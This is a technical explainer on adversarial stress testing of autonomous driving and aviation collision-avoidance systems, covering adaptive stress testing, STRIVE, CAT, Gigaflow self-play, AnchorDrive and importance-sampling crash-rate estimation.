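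Genie 3 also produces no reward, because it doesn't receive the agent's goal. Something else has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded, which raises the same problem that Faldor and colleagues had with vision-language models. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the next version in *Genie 4* (2026). Google uses Gemini 3.8 Flash with it to analyze the frames, plan steps and check whether each step is complete. Genie 4 also adds sound and more realistic physics and human movement. Gangwar reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) that only selected testers have access so far.

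Genie 4's worlds still change when they shouldn't. In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) collected errors that viewers had spotted in Google's demonstrations. A castle tower changed from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist acquired a helmet although the prompt specified a rider without one. Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift, but it shortened the demonstration clips, so viewers can't tell from them how often this happens. It also published no benchmark that compares the simulated physics with measurements. Popular AI suggests repeatable tests, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and coming back to check whether it is still there.

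Occasional changes in the scenery may do little harm during training, and might even discourage memorisation. Wrong physics is worse, because an agent can learn a movement that works only in the generated world. In testing, drift makes failures hard to interpret. If an agent can't return to a door because the door has vanished, its failure is no more evidence against it than failure in a maze with no route to the goal. The same problem could arise in Waymo's driving simulator, which is built on Genie 3, if a cyclist vanished behind a parked van.

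## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the likeliest path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that are likely to occur, whereas MADRID searched for a football team's mistakes regardless of how likely each position was in a real match. The tester is a reinforcement-learning agent that disturbs a simulation step by step until the system under test fails. The agent receives more reward for more likely disturbances.

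### Near-collisions in the air

The method comes from aviation. Since 1993, large airliners have carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later began developing a successor, ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) searched for near mid-air collisions involving a prototype of ACAS X. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 1.5 million random encounters, ACAS X had cut the risk of such an event to 0.28% of the risk without any such system, compared with 0.8% for TCAS. Random simulation would therefore take a very long time to produce a useful number of failures.

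The simulation advances one second at a time. Pilots fly as they like until ACAS X gives an instruction, which they start to follow five seconds later. A statistical model fitted to radar data from across US airspace gives the probability of each turn, climb or change of speed. These maneuvers are the disturbances that the tester controls.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the tester could not read. Lee and colleagues therefore let the tester choose a seed for the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds in the same order always reproduce the same encounter, so the list of seeds chosen so far can stand in for the hidden state.

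### A charge for improbable steps

The reward at each step is

- 0 if a near-collision has occurred
- −∞ if the simulation has ended without one
- log P(s_(t+1) | s_t) at every other step

where P(s_(t+1) | s_t) is the probability of moving from the current state to the next one. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the third line is a charge that grows as the step becomes less likely. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and then taking the logarithm. The total reward of a path that ends in failure is therefore the logarithm of that path's probability, and the highest reward belongs to the likeliest failure.

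Suppose one path reaches a collision through three violent manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.01. Its reward is 3 × ln 0.01 = −13.8. Another path reaches a collision in ten steps, each with a probability of 0.5, and earns 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9. The longer path has the higher reward and is about a thousand times more likely, with a probability of roughly one in a thousand compared with one in a million. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each would earn −1.1, but if they ended without a collision, the final penalty would outweigh everything else.

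An infinite penalty makes all harmless paths equally bad, whether the aircraft pass close together or far apart. For the ACAS X experiments, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a large finite penalty that depends on how close the aircraft came, which steers the search towards near-collisions.

### Growing a tree of encounters

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a choice of seed, and each path from the root is the beginning of an encounter. The program follows promising branches, adds a new one, and completes the encounter with random seeds. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate for every branch on the path. Among existing branches, it follows the one with the highest value of

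Q(s, a) + c × √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the average total reward after choosing seed a at point s, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried that seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and c sets how strongly. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the program adds new ones slowly. With the settings for ACAS X, a point with 100 visits has about 25 branches.

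The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account, reports that random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft situations.

Most of the failures combined several unlucky events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb. In others, a pilot at first manoeuvred hard against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass.

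The most useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. This failure had a likelihood score of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was caught between two others. These scores are probability densities, which can rank paths but do not give the chance of a near-collision on a real flight. They also leave out how likely the starting situation was. For three aircraft, the researchers placed them on a circle, all heading for the centre.

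### A car approaching a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The simulation's state is each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. At every step, the tester sets six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. The tester can therefore cause a crash through the pedestrian's movement, a sensor error or both.

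The car uses a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic at a safe distance. It treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the tester would exploit it.

Their reward is

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the final distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out
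- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the expected action, allowing for the typical spread of each of the action's six numbers. In the expected action, the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, and the sensor makes no error.

This penalty is only a stand-in for log-probability, and it can rank paths wrongly. One action with M = 9 receives a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3, while nine actions with M = 1 receive a total of 9 × ln 2, or 6.2. But the pedestrian model is a bell curve, in which log-probability falls by M²/2, so the single action lowers it by 40.5 and the nine actions together lower it by 4.5. The reward is therefore higher for the far less likely path. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend a penalty proportional to log-probability,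 although their own crossing example uses M itself, which would penalize the two paths equally.

### Tree search against a neural network

Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the state as input and outputs an average and a spread for each of the tester's actions. Both methods found a crash in all three starting situations tested. A reward closer to zero means the path to the crash needed less unusual behaviour.

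| Starting situation | Tree search, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Same path without sensor noise | Deep RL, simulator steps | Deep RL, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

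The neural network found better paths than tree search in all three situations. The network controls each action separately, whereas in tree search one seed sets every random number for a step. Tree search therefore can't reduce the sensor noise or hold one pedestrian steady while it moves the other, and small unnecessary disturbances add up over the path.

The network's advantage in speed is less clear. The step counts for tree search are the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, because Koren and colleagues considered that many runs necessary for confidence in the result. A single run in the second situation reached a crash after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network used. Tree search also needs only control of the random seeds, whereas this network needed to read the simulation's state.

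In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train a tester to steer several ships towards one that has a collision-avoidance system. Part of the state is hidden from the tester, so it uses a network with memory to compensate with earlier observations. It chooses waypoints rather than moment-by-moment rudder and engine commands, because earlier testers with direct control had produced jerky, unrealistic pursuits. After training, the tester was also effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

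### Crashes that were the pedestrian's fault

In the first and third crossing situations, a pedestrian turned and walked into the path of the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these crashes and concluded that the car's designer had nothing to fix in these cases. In the second situation, the pedestrian walked almost normally, but the car reacted too late because it had ignored the pedestrian while they were on the kerb. The remedy was to make the car take account of people beyond the edge of the road.

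An unavoidable crash is like a maze with no path to the goal. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tried to exclude such crashes with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for deciding who is to blame. The rules use speed, reaction time and braking to calculate a safe distance. At 11.1 metres per second, with the strong braking and zero reaction time the paper assumes, a car needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. Half a second of reaction time would add at least 5.5 metres. Once two road users are too close both lengthways and sideways, each must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough.

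Under the new reward, a crash counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the time steps. Corso and colleagues trained a tester with each reward and sampled 1,000 paths from each tester. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most crashes. With the new one, it behaved improperly in every crash, and for over a quarter of the time in most of them. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

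But a car that is blameless under these rules may still have been able to avoid the crash. Its response counts as improper only when a collision is already imminent, so it can escape blame even if a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

In aviation, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used a comparison closer to regret. They ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulations with the same seeds, and rewarded the tester when one system failed and the other did not. TCAS here plays the role of PAIRED's antagonist, because its success suggests that the failure was avoidable. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 39 on which only TCAS failed. In some of the cases where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer to give fewer unnecessary alerts, which occasionally leaves too little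 time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

The comparison is imperfect because the same seeds can produce different pilot behaviour once the two systems give different instructions. The second system may therefore have been tested on an easier encounter.

### Likely according to the model

The tester finds paths that are likely under the analyst's model, and the model may be wrong. Koren and colleagues' simulated pedestrian holds course on average whatever the car does, but a real pedestrian might look up and stop. In the aircraft simulation, pilots never receive the early traffic alerts that would make them more careful. Lee and colleagues therefore believe that sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts. The main reply to this objection is to fit the model to recorded behaviour, and the aircraft model has already been fitted this way for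 ordinary flying.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the method needs accurate models and may converge on a failure that is only locally the likeliest. They also point out that the probability of the likeliest failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound holds only if the search has found the likeliest failure, and it applies to each failure separately. A thousand other failures, each a tenth as likely, would together be a hundred times as likely as that one. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) addresses this by training a generative model on the whole distribution of failures. The model learns which sequences of sensor errors lead to a collision at a four-way junction.

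Some recent work drops the probability term. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) searches for collisions on street maps of Hong Kong, with ordinary simulated drivers around the vehicle that the search controls. It penalises harsh acceleration, sharp turns and unsafe gaps, and rewards crashes that differ from earlier ones. The search ended in a collision in 85% of runs, compared with 75.6% without the added terms, and it mostly used hard braking, a plausible cause of real crashes. Smooth driving is easier to define than probable driving, but almost nobody would take some smooth paths.

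### Twenty-five copies of one crash

A search that has found one likely failure is rewarded for finding it again. Corso and colleagues searched for 25 failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians, counting any approach within half a metre as a failure. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car, usually one that had already stopped well short of the crossing.

They then added a reward for paths that differ from those already found. The program divides each path into n segments, takes the centre of each, and averages the distances between matching centres:

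D = (1/n) × Σ_i ‖c_i − c′_i‖

where c_i and c′_i are the centres of segment i on the two paths. With this reward, 15 of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's doing. In four, the leading car braked too little, and in six the second car followed the first too closely. The original search had missed both of these faults in the driving software.

The number of failures found is a poor guide to the number of faults, because paths that differ on the map can expose the same fault. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a different search method that mutates scenarios. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they reduced to 156 distinct cases and then 15 root causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared.

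Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* that scenarios with very different starting speeds and positions can end in nearly the same dangerous moment. They therefore compare scenarios by the angles between the vehicles at that moment.

### When the search finds nothing

The search for ACAS X failures found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable from those starting points or the search was too short. This kind of search can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but it can't rule out failures it doesn't find.

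A search that finds no failures doesn't even give the statistical assurance of random testing, because the rule of three doesn't apply when the tester picks the encounters. It is still some evidence, especially if the same search quickly found faults in an earlier version of the software. But it may also have found nothing because the tester was weak. The predecessor of Sitorus and colleagues' method controlled a single ship and found only near-collisions, so its developers proposed adding more hostile ships.

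The evidence for ACAS X came from both simulations and flights. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues report that near-collisions were 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS in 75 million simulated encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major flight tests during development and a nine-month evaluation in aircraft flying across the United States.

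## Dangerous traffic generated from recorded driving

Adaptive stress testing needs a model of how likely each movement is. An engineer can write down a bell curve for one or two pedestrians at a crossing, but nobody can set the probabilities by hand for a junction with a dozen vehicles, where every driver responds to the others and to the road layout. Newer generators learn these probabilities from recordings. They take a few seconds of real traffic and change what the other road users do next until the car under test crashes.

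### STRIVE: searching a learned model of traffic

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a scenario generator. It starts from eight-second scenes in nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. STRIVE keeps the first two seconds of each scene as recorded and rewrites the other six.

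Its traffic model is a neural network that predicts how a scene could continue. The network summarises each vehicle's next six seconds as a list of 32 numbers, called a latent vector. One part of the network turns these vectors into accelerations, step by step, and a simple formula for how cars steer converts the accelerations into paths. Another part uses each vehicle's recent movement and the map to produce a bell curve of plausible latent vectors. The farther a vector is from the centre of the curve, the more unusual the driving it produces.

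STRIVE searches for a crash by adjusting the latent vectors. A small change to a vector gives another smooth path, whereas a small random change to a list of positions could make a car jump sideways. The target is a planner, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes. At each of 200 steps, the program runs the planner in the current traffic and changes the vectors to reduce

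J = 2 × Σ_i Σ_t δ_(i,t) × d_(i,t)² − (1/N) × Σ_i w_i × log p(z_i)

In the first part, the collision term, d_(i,t) is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's car at time t. The weights δ add to 1 and are largest where the distance is smallest. A vehicle 3 metres away gets about 150 times the weight of one 8 metres away, so the search mostly moves the vehicle that is already closest to a crash. Vehicles behind the planner's car get no weight, which discourages deliberate rear-end collisions.

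The second part is the realism term. N is the number of vehicles, z_i is a vehicle's latent vector, p(z_i) is its probability density under the bell curve, and w_i is the weight given to improbable motion. Further penalties keep the scene close to the recording and stop the other vehicles from hitting each other or leaving the road.

STRIVE has no access to the planner's internal workings, so it can't directly calculate how a change in traffic would alter the planner's path. Instead, it uses the traffic model to approximate that path and calculates the adjustments to the traffic from the approximation. For a rule-based planner, the approximated path was on average 1.2 metres from the real one, less than a third of a car's length. Generating a scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes.

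### How much realism to demand

The recordings used to train the traffic model contain no crashes, so the model assigns a low probability to any crash. Rempe and colleagues found that vehicles had difficulty colliding with the planner when the realism weight was large. They therefore set the weight close to 0.005 for the likely attacker and close to 1 for distant vehicles, so that the attacker can behave unusually while the traffic around it stays normal.

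They tested this on nearly 500 scenes in which some vehicle could plausibly reach the planner's car. The rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. They then removed parts of the objective to see what each one did:

| Version of STRIVE | Scenes with a crash | Crashes with a known escape | Attackers that left the road | Attacker's mean acceleration (m/s²) |
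|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 27.4% | 86.8% | 13.3% | 1.30 |
| No realism term | 27.2% | 83.9% | 19.1% | 1.29 |
| No penalty for leaving the recording | 34.6% | 80.1% | 18.3% | 1.40 |
| Same, with equal realism weights for all vehicles | 30.5% | 76.1% | 14.2% | 1.34 |
| Same, with every vehicle attacking at once | 45.9% | 58.1% | 26.4% | 2.01 |

Removing the realism term did not increase crashes, but more attackers cut across ground where cars can't drive. The effect was modest because the other penalties and the steering formula still limited what vehicles could do. Raising the attacker's weight to match everyone else's reduced crashes from 34.6% to 30.5% and made the attacker's motion far more typical of the recordings.

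Requiring too much realism can also exclude dangers that do happen. STRIVE had trouble making a parked car pull out in front of the planner because parked cars rarely do so in the recordings. The realism term measures how common a movement is in the data, and a few hours of recording don't reliably show which rare movements are possible.

### Checking that the crash was avoidable

The third column of the table comes from a second search. The program keeps the other vehicles on their paths and looks for a path on which the planner's car would have avoided the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. This search serves the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist, which shows that a level is solvable by succeeding on it.

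The search can make both kinds of error. It knows the whole scene in advance, so it can avoid an attack before there is any sign of one. In one example, its solution was not to enter the roundabout where the crash would happen, but a driver without that knowledge might have had no reason to wait. A failed search also doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable. When Rempe and colleagues tried different planner settings on the discarded scenes, an average of 11.8% of settings avoided the crash, compared with 29.8% on the scenes with a known escape.

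### Tuning a planner on its own crashes

Finding crashes is useful only if developers can use them to improve the planner. Rempe and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings, such as maximum speed and how much collision risk to accept, and chose the one with the fewest crashes. They then tested it on new scenes:

| How they tuned the planner | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Crashes in generated scenes |
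|---|---|---|
| On ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| On ordinary and generated scenes together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for danger, with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Adding generated scenes made the planner safer in dangerous situations but worse in ordinary traffic, because it used the same settings for both, and those that helped in emergencies were too aggressive for normal driving. The solution was to keep the ordinary settings and add a small network that uses the last two seconds of traffic to switch to emergency settings when needed. This kept most of the improvement without extra crashes in ordinary scenes.

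The ordinary crash rates are high partly because the recorded cars are replayed and don't react to the planner, which causes many of the crashes. Even choosing the best settings separately for every scene would leave a crash rate of 3.2%.

### CAT: new attacks as the driver improves

STRIVE is too slow for training a driver from scratch, which can take thousands of attempts. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, describes a faster generator for this purpose. The loop alternates between generating scenes and training the driver, but the attacker follows a fixed path within each attempt.

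The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and last nine seconds, of which CAT can change the last eight. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The program picks a recorded scene and one vehicle to act as the attacker.
2. A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths for that vehicle, each with a probability.
3. The program compares each path with the driver's five most recent attempts at the scene and picks the path with the highest score.
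4. The driver attempts the altered scene and learns from it, and the program stores the new attempt for next time.

The score of path i is

score_i = P_i × Σ_j Q_j × 0.99^(k_ij)

where P_i is the predicted probability of the path, Q_j is the likelihood of the driver's recent attempt j, and k_ij is the time step at which the two would collide. If they wouldn't collide, the term is zero. Suppose the five attempts are equally likely and the timing is the same. A path with a 10% probability that would hit the driver in one attempt then scores the same as a path with a 2% probability that would hit it in all five. The score thus trades danger against realism, as STRIVE's objective does, but at a fixed rate.

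Once the driver learns to brake for a cut-in, that path no longer hits the driver's car in recent attempts, so the program picks another. However, CAT doesn't check whether the driver can escape. Its stated goal is minimax, which led other generators to build impossible levels. Its main safeguard is that the attacker must take one of the 32 predicted paths.

Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others:

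| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, adversarial scenes | Route completed, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

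Training against the hand-written attacks made drivers safer but so cautious that they completed much less of the route. Crash rates should therefore be reported with route completion. CAT cut crashes by a third in both kinds of scene and hardly changed route completion in ordinary traffic. Regenerating the attacks during training clearly helped, since attacks prepared in advance against the recorded human driver reduced crashes much less.

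The drivers trained with CAT did not get worse at ordinary driving, whereas STRIVE's planner did. The most likely reason is that they had more room to improve. Rempe and colleagues started with a planner already tuned close to its limit on ordinary scenes, while a driver that crashes in a fifth of nine-second scenes can still learn basic skills from an attack, such as keeping its distance. CAT's results therefore don't show that a competent driver could train on attacks without getting worse at ordinary driving. The adversarial test scenes also came from CAT, so some of the improvement on them may be specific to the kinds of attack CAT generates.

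### Gigaflow: self-play without an attacker

Apple researchers trained a far more reliable simulated driver without recordings or a dedicated attacker. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a simulator called Gigaflow, which places up to 150 road users on a synthetic map and gives each one a destination. A single neural network controls them all and learns from all their experiences, which is called self-play.

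Danger comes from differences between the road users. Each gets its own random reward weights for behaviours such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their goals or weights, so it has to cope with unpredictable behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026) builds on the same idea in a later simulator and describes self-play as an automatic curriculum, because the surrounding traffic improves along with the agent.

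Most of this traffic is uneventful, and the network soon learns to predict its outcome. Gigaflow discards up to 80% of its training samples and keeps those where the result differed most from the prediction. Prioritized Level Replay selects whole levels in a similar way.

A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In a long test among copies of itself, the trained driver averaged more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers. This comparison favors Gigaflow because its driver receives other vehicles' positions directly, with only simple simulated noise, and shares the road with drivers that learned alongside it.

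Tests with unfamiliar traffic are more informative. Without further training, the driver beat the previous best results on three benchmarks:

- On CARLA, which uses synthetic towns and scripted hazards, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes.
- On nuPlan, based on recorded drives, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The team judged nine unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise. In four others, pedestrians walked into the car, and in two, other vehicles ran red lights.
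- On Waymax, based on the same Waymo dataset as CAT's scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team judged five of them avoidable and the driver's fault.

Apple's team made these judgements about its own driver, though it published videos of every case. The Gigaflow driver had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so CARLA was more familiar to it than the other two. We can't tell from these results whether self-play is better than generated attacks, because the Gigaflow driver trained for at least 100,000 times as many steps as CAT's and the two were tested in different simulators.

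Gigaflow did not directly test for forgetting, but it is reassuring that ordinary traffic was always part of training and that scores on all three benchmarks levelled off as training continued. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in the same simulator and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

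Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach with much smaller networks and a map of Tartu, Estonia. The network that was better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's driver, but scored only 17 to 29 on the CARLA routes, largely because it broke traffic rules. Many of its red-light violations occurred because the two simulators define them differently. In about 16% of the violations, however, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the red light. It received no penalty for this because the simulated stop line covered only its own lane.

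The cars also got stuck when one met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking, because both braked and neither made room. In training, the other car would have been running the same network and might have moved. According to *SPACeR* (2025), a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads is that drivers that learn only from each other can develop habits that people don't share. Its method rewards the driver for behaving as a model of human traffic predicts. Other researchers put an adversary back into self-play. *Pictura* (Yin and colleagues, 2026) mentions versions in which a teacher proposes scenarios that are hard but solvable.

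### AnchorDrive: a described crash, redrawn to look real

None of these methods lets an engineer ask for a particular crash. Language models make this possible, but the paths they generate tend to be jerky. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise a little at a time, produce smooth paths but don't take instructions in words. Several recent generators combine the two. In LD-Scene (2025), a language model writes a formula that steers the diffusion model towards the requested crash. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that complicated interactions are hard to express as formulas, and has the language model drive the cars instead.

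AnchorDrive starts from a motorway scene recorded by drone and an instruction such as "the attacker changes lanes and brakes, causing a rear-end collision". Every 0.4 seconds, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses the next manoeuvre and acceleration for the attacker and its target. A second prompt checks whether the plan advances the requested crash without either vehicle hitting anyone else or leaving the road, and returns the plan for revision if it doesn't. The other vehicles follow the recording.

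The language model then picks up to ten anchor points for each of the two cars, such as where the lane change starts and where the collision happens. The diffusion model redraws the paths of all the vehicles in 50 steps. At each step, the program nudges the paths to reduce

J = λ₁ × (squared distance from the anchor points) + λ₂ × (near-misses with bystanders) + λ₃ × (distance beyond the road edge)

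where the three λs set the balance. Between the anchor points, the diffusion model is free to smooth out sudden accelerations, pull a car back onto the road and let the surrounding traffic react.

| Method | Attacker hit its target | Either car hit a bystander | Distance from real driving | Matched the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMscenario (language model only) | 83% | 23% | 7.64 | 78% |
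| LD-Scene | 69% | 2% | 0.72 | 55% |
| AnchorDrive without the diffusion stage | 91% | 6% | 2.43 | 85% |
| AnchorDrive | 86% | 0% | 1.15 | 81% |

AnchorDrive's diffusion stage halved the generated traffic's distance from real driving but slightly reduced the number of crashes. LD-Scene's traffic was even closer to real driving, but it matched the requested scene only about half the time. AnchorDrive used its own re-implementations of both rival methods and ran every test on motorways.

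The realism score covers only speed and acceleration. For speed, the program sorts the real and generated values from lowest to highest, pairs them off and averages the differences. It does the same for acceleration, then averages the two results. The score doesn't depend on the order of events, so a car that went through the right speeds in a jumbled sequence would get a perfect score for speed. A perfect score might not be desirable, since a scene with emergency braking ought to differ from ordinary driving.

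### What a collision rate measures

In AnchorDrive, the language model steers the target as well as the attacker, so the 86% is not a failure rate for any driving system. In one published example, the anchor points put the attacker in the target's lane, 10 metres ahead from centre to centre, nearly three seconds before the final point. The target continues at about 90 km/h without braking. A real driving system in its place would probably slow down, which might prevent the crash.

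Even when the target is a separate driver, the rate depends heavily on which one. Zhang and colleagues ran several generators against three drivers on the same 100 scenes:

| Traffic | Replay of the recorded car | Standard car-following formula | Trained driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| CAT | 91% | 86% | 69% |

A replayed car can't brake or swerve, so it is the easiest target. The car-following formula crashed in a third of the unaltered scenes, so its 82% and 86% crash rates include crashes that the generator didn't cause. Rates from different studies aren't comparable either. STRIVE hit the replayed car in 85% of these scenes, but in only 43.7% of the nuScenes scenes in its own study.

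Engineers cannot correct for unfairness just by counting the crashes that the tested car had a known way to avoid. STRIVE produced such a crash in about 27% of scenes when every vehicle attacked at once, compared with 24% under its full objective. The version in which every vehicle attacks therefore scores higher, even though its attackers left the road twice as often. Zhou and colleagues found no standard measure of scenario quality in their survey, and these results suggest that a single score could easily be raised without improving the scenarios.

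A developer can learn more from the types of crash than from the crash rate. Rempe and colleagues sorted STRIVE's crashes into ten groups by the attacker's direction of approach and the way it was facing. Most of the head-on crashes and those from behind happened with every combination of planner settings they tried, because the planner was designed without a way to change lanes.

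## The Michigan tests: estimating crash rates with adversarial traffic

Henry Liu's research group at the University of Michigan uses adversarial traffic to estimate how often a tested car would crash in ordinary traffic. The adversarial traffic changes the probability of each dangerous event by a known factor, and the group corrects for that factor in its estimate. STRIVE, CAT and AnchorDrive make crashes much more common than they are on real roads, but they don't track how much more common.

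### Counting a crash as a fraction of a crash

The technique is importance sampling, which works like weighting in an opinion poll. A pollster who wants to hear from more farmers can interview ten times as many as their share of the population warrants, then give each farmer's answer a tenth of the usual weight so that the national average is still correct.

In a driving test, let x stand for everything the other road users do during one drive. P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the adversarial traffic. The crash rate in ordinary traffic is

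P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × P(x) = Σ P(crash | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second sum equals the first because it only multiplies and divides each term by q(x). But a tester can estimate the second sum by running drives in adversarial traffic and counting each crash as P(x)/q(x) of a crash, a ratio called the weight.

Suppose a car crashes once in a million drives. The standard error of a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so a tester needs 100 crashes for a standard error of 10%. In ordinary traffic, that takes about 100 million simulated drives. Now suppose adversarial traffic makes every kind of crash 10,000 times as likely, or one in a hundred drives. About 10,000 drives then produce 100 crashes. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

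The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every drive that could end in a crash. If half of the car's crashes in ordinary traffic involve someone driving the wrong way, and the adversarial traffic never includes a wrong-way driver, the estimate will be half the true rate. The standard error will still look small, so the tester can't detect the error from the results.

Wildly varying weights can be just as misleading. Suppose the adversarial traffic does include wrong-way drivers, but they cause a crash only once in a million drives. Each of these crashes counts as half a crash, and every other crash counts as 1/20,000 of one. In 99 out of 100 experiments of 10,000 drives, no wrong-way crash happens and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other experiment, one wrong-way crash makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, but that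 means only that its average over all the experiments is correct, and a tester runs just one experiment.

### Altering one vehicle at a time

Weights vary most when the adversarial traffic changes many decisions, because the weight of a drive is the product of one ratio for each changed decision. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average weight is then 1 however long the drive lasts. But after 100 changed decisions, a typical weight is 0.75^50, less than one in a million, and a few drives with enormous weights keep the average at 1.

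Earlier studies had therefore applied importance sampling only to short manoeuvres by a few vehicles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous motorway traffic by changing only a little of the vehicles' behaviour. In its naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), nearly all vehicles behave normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments one vehicle does something dangerous. The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

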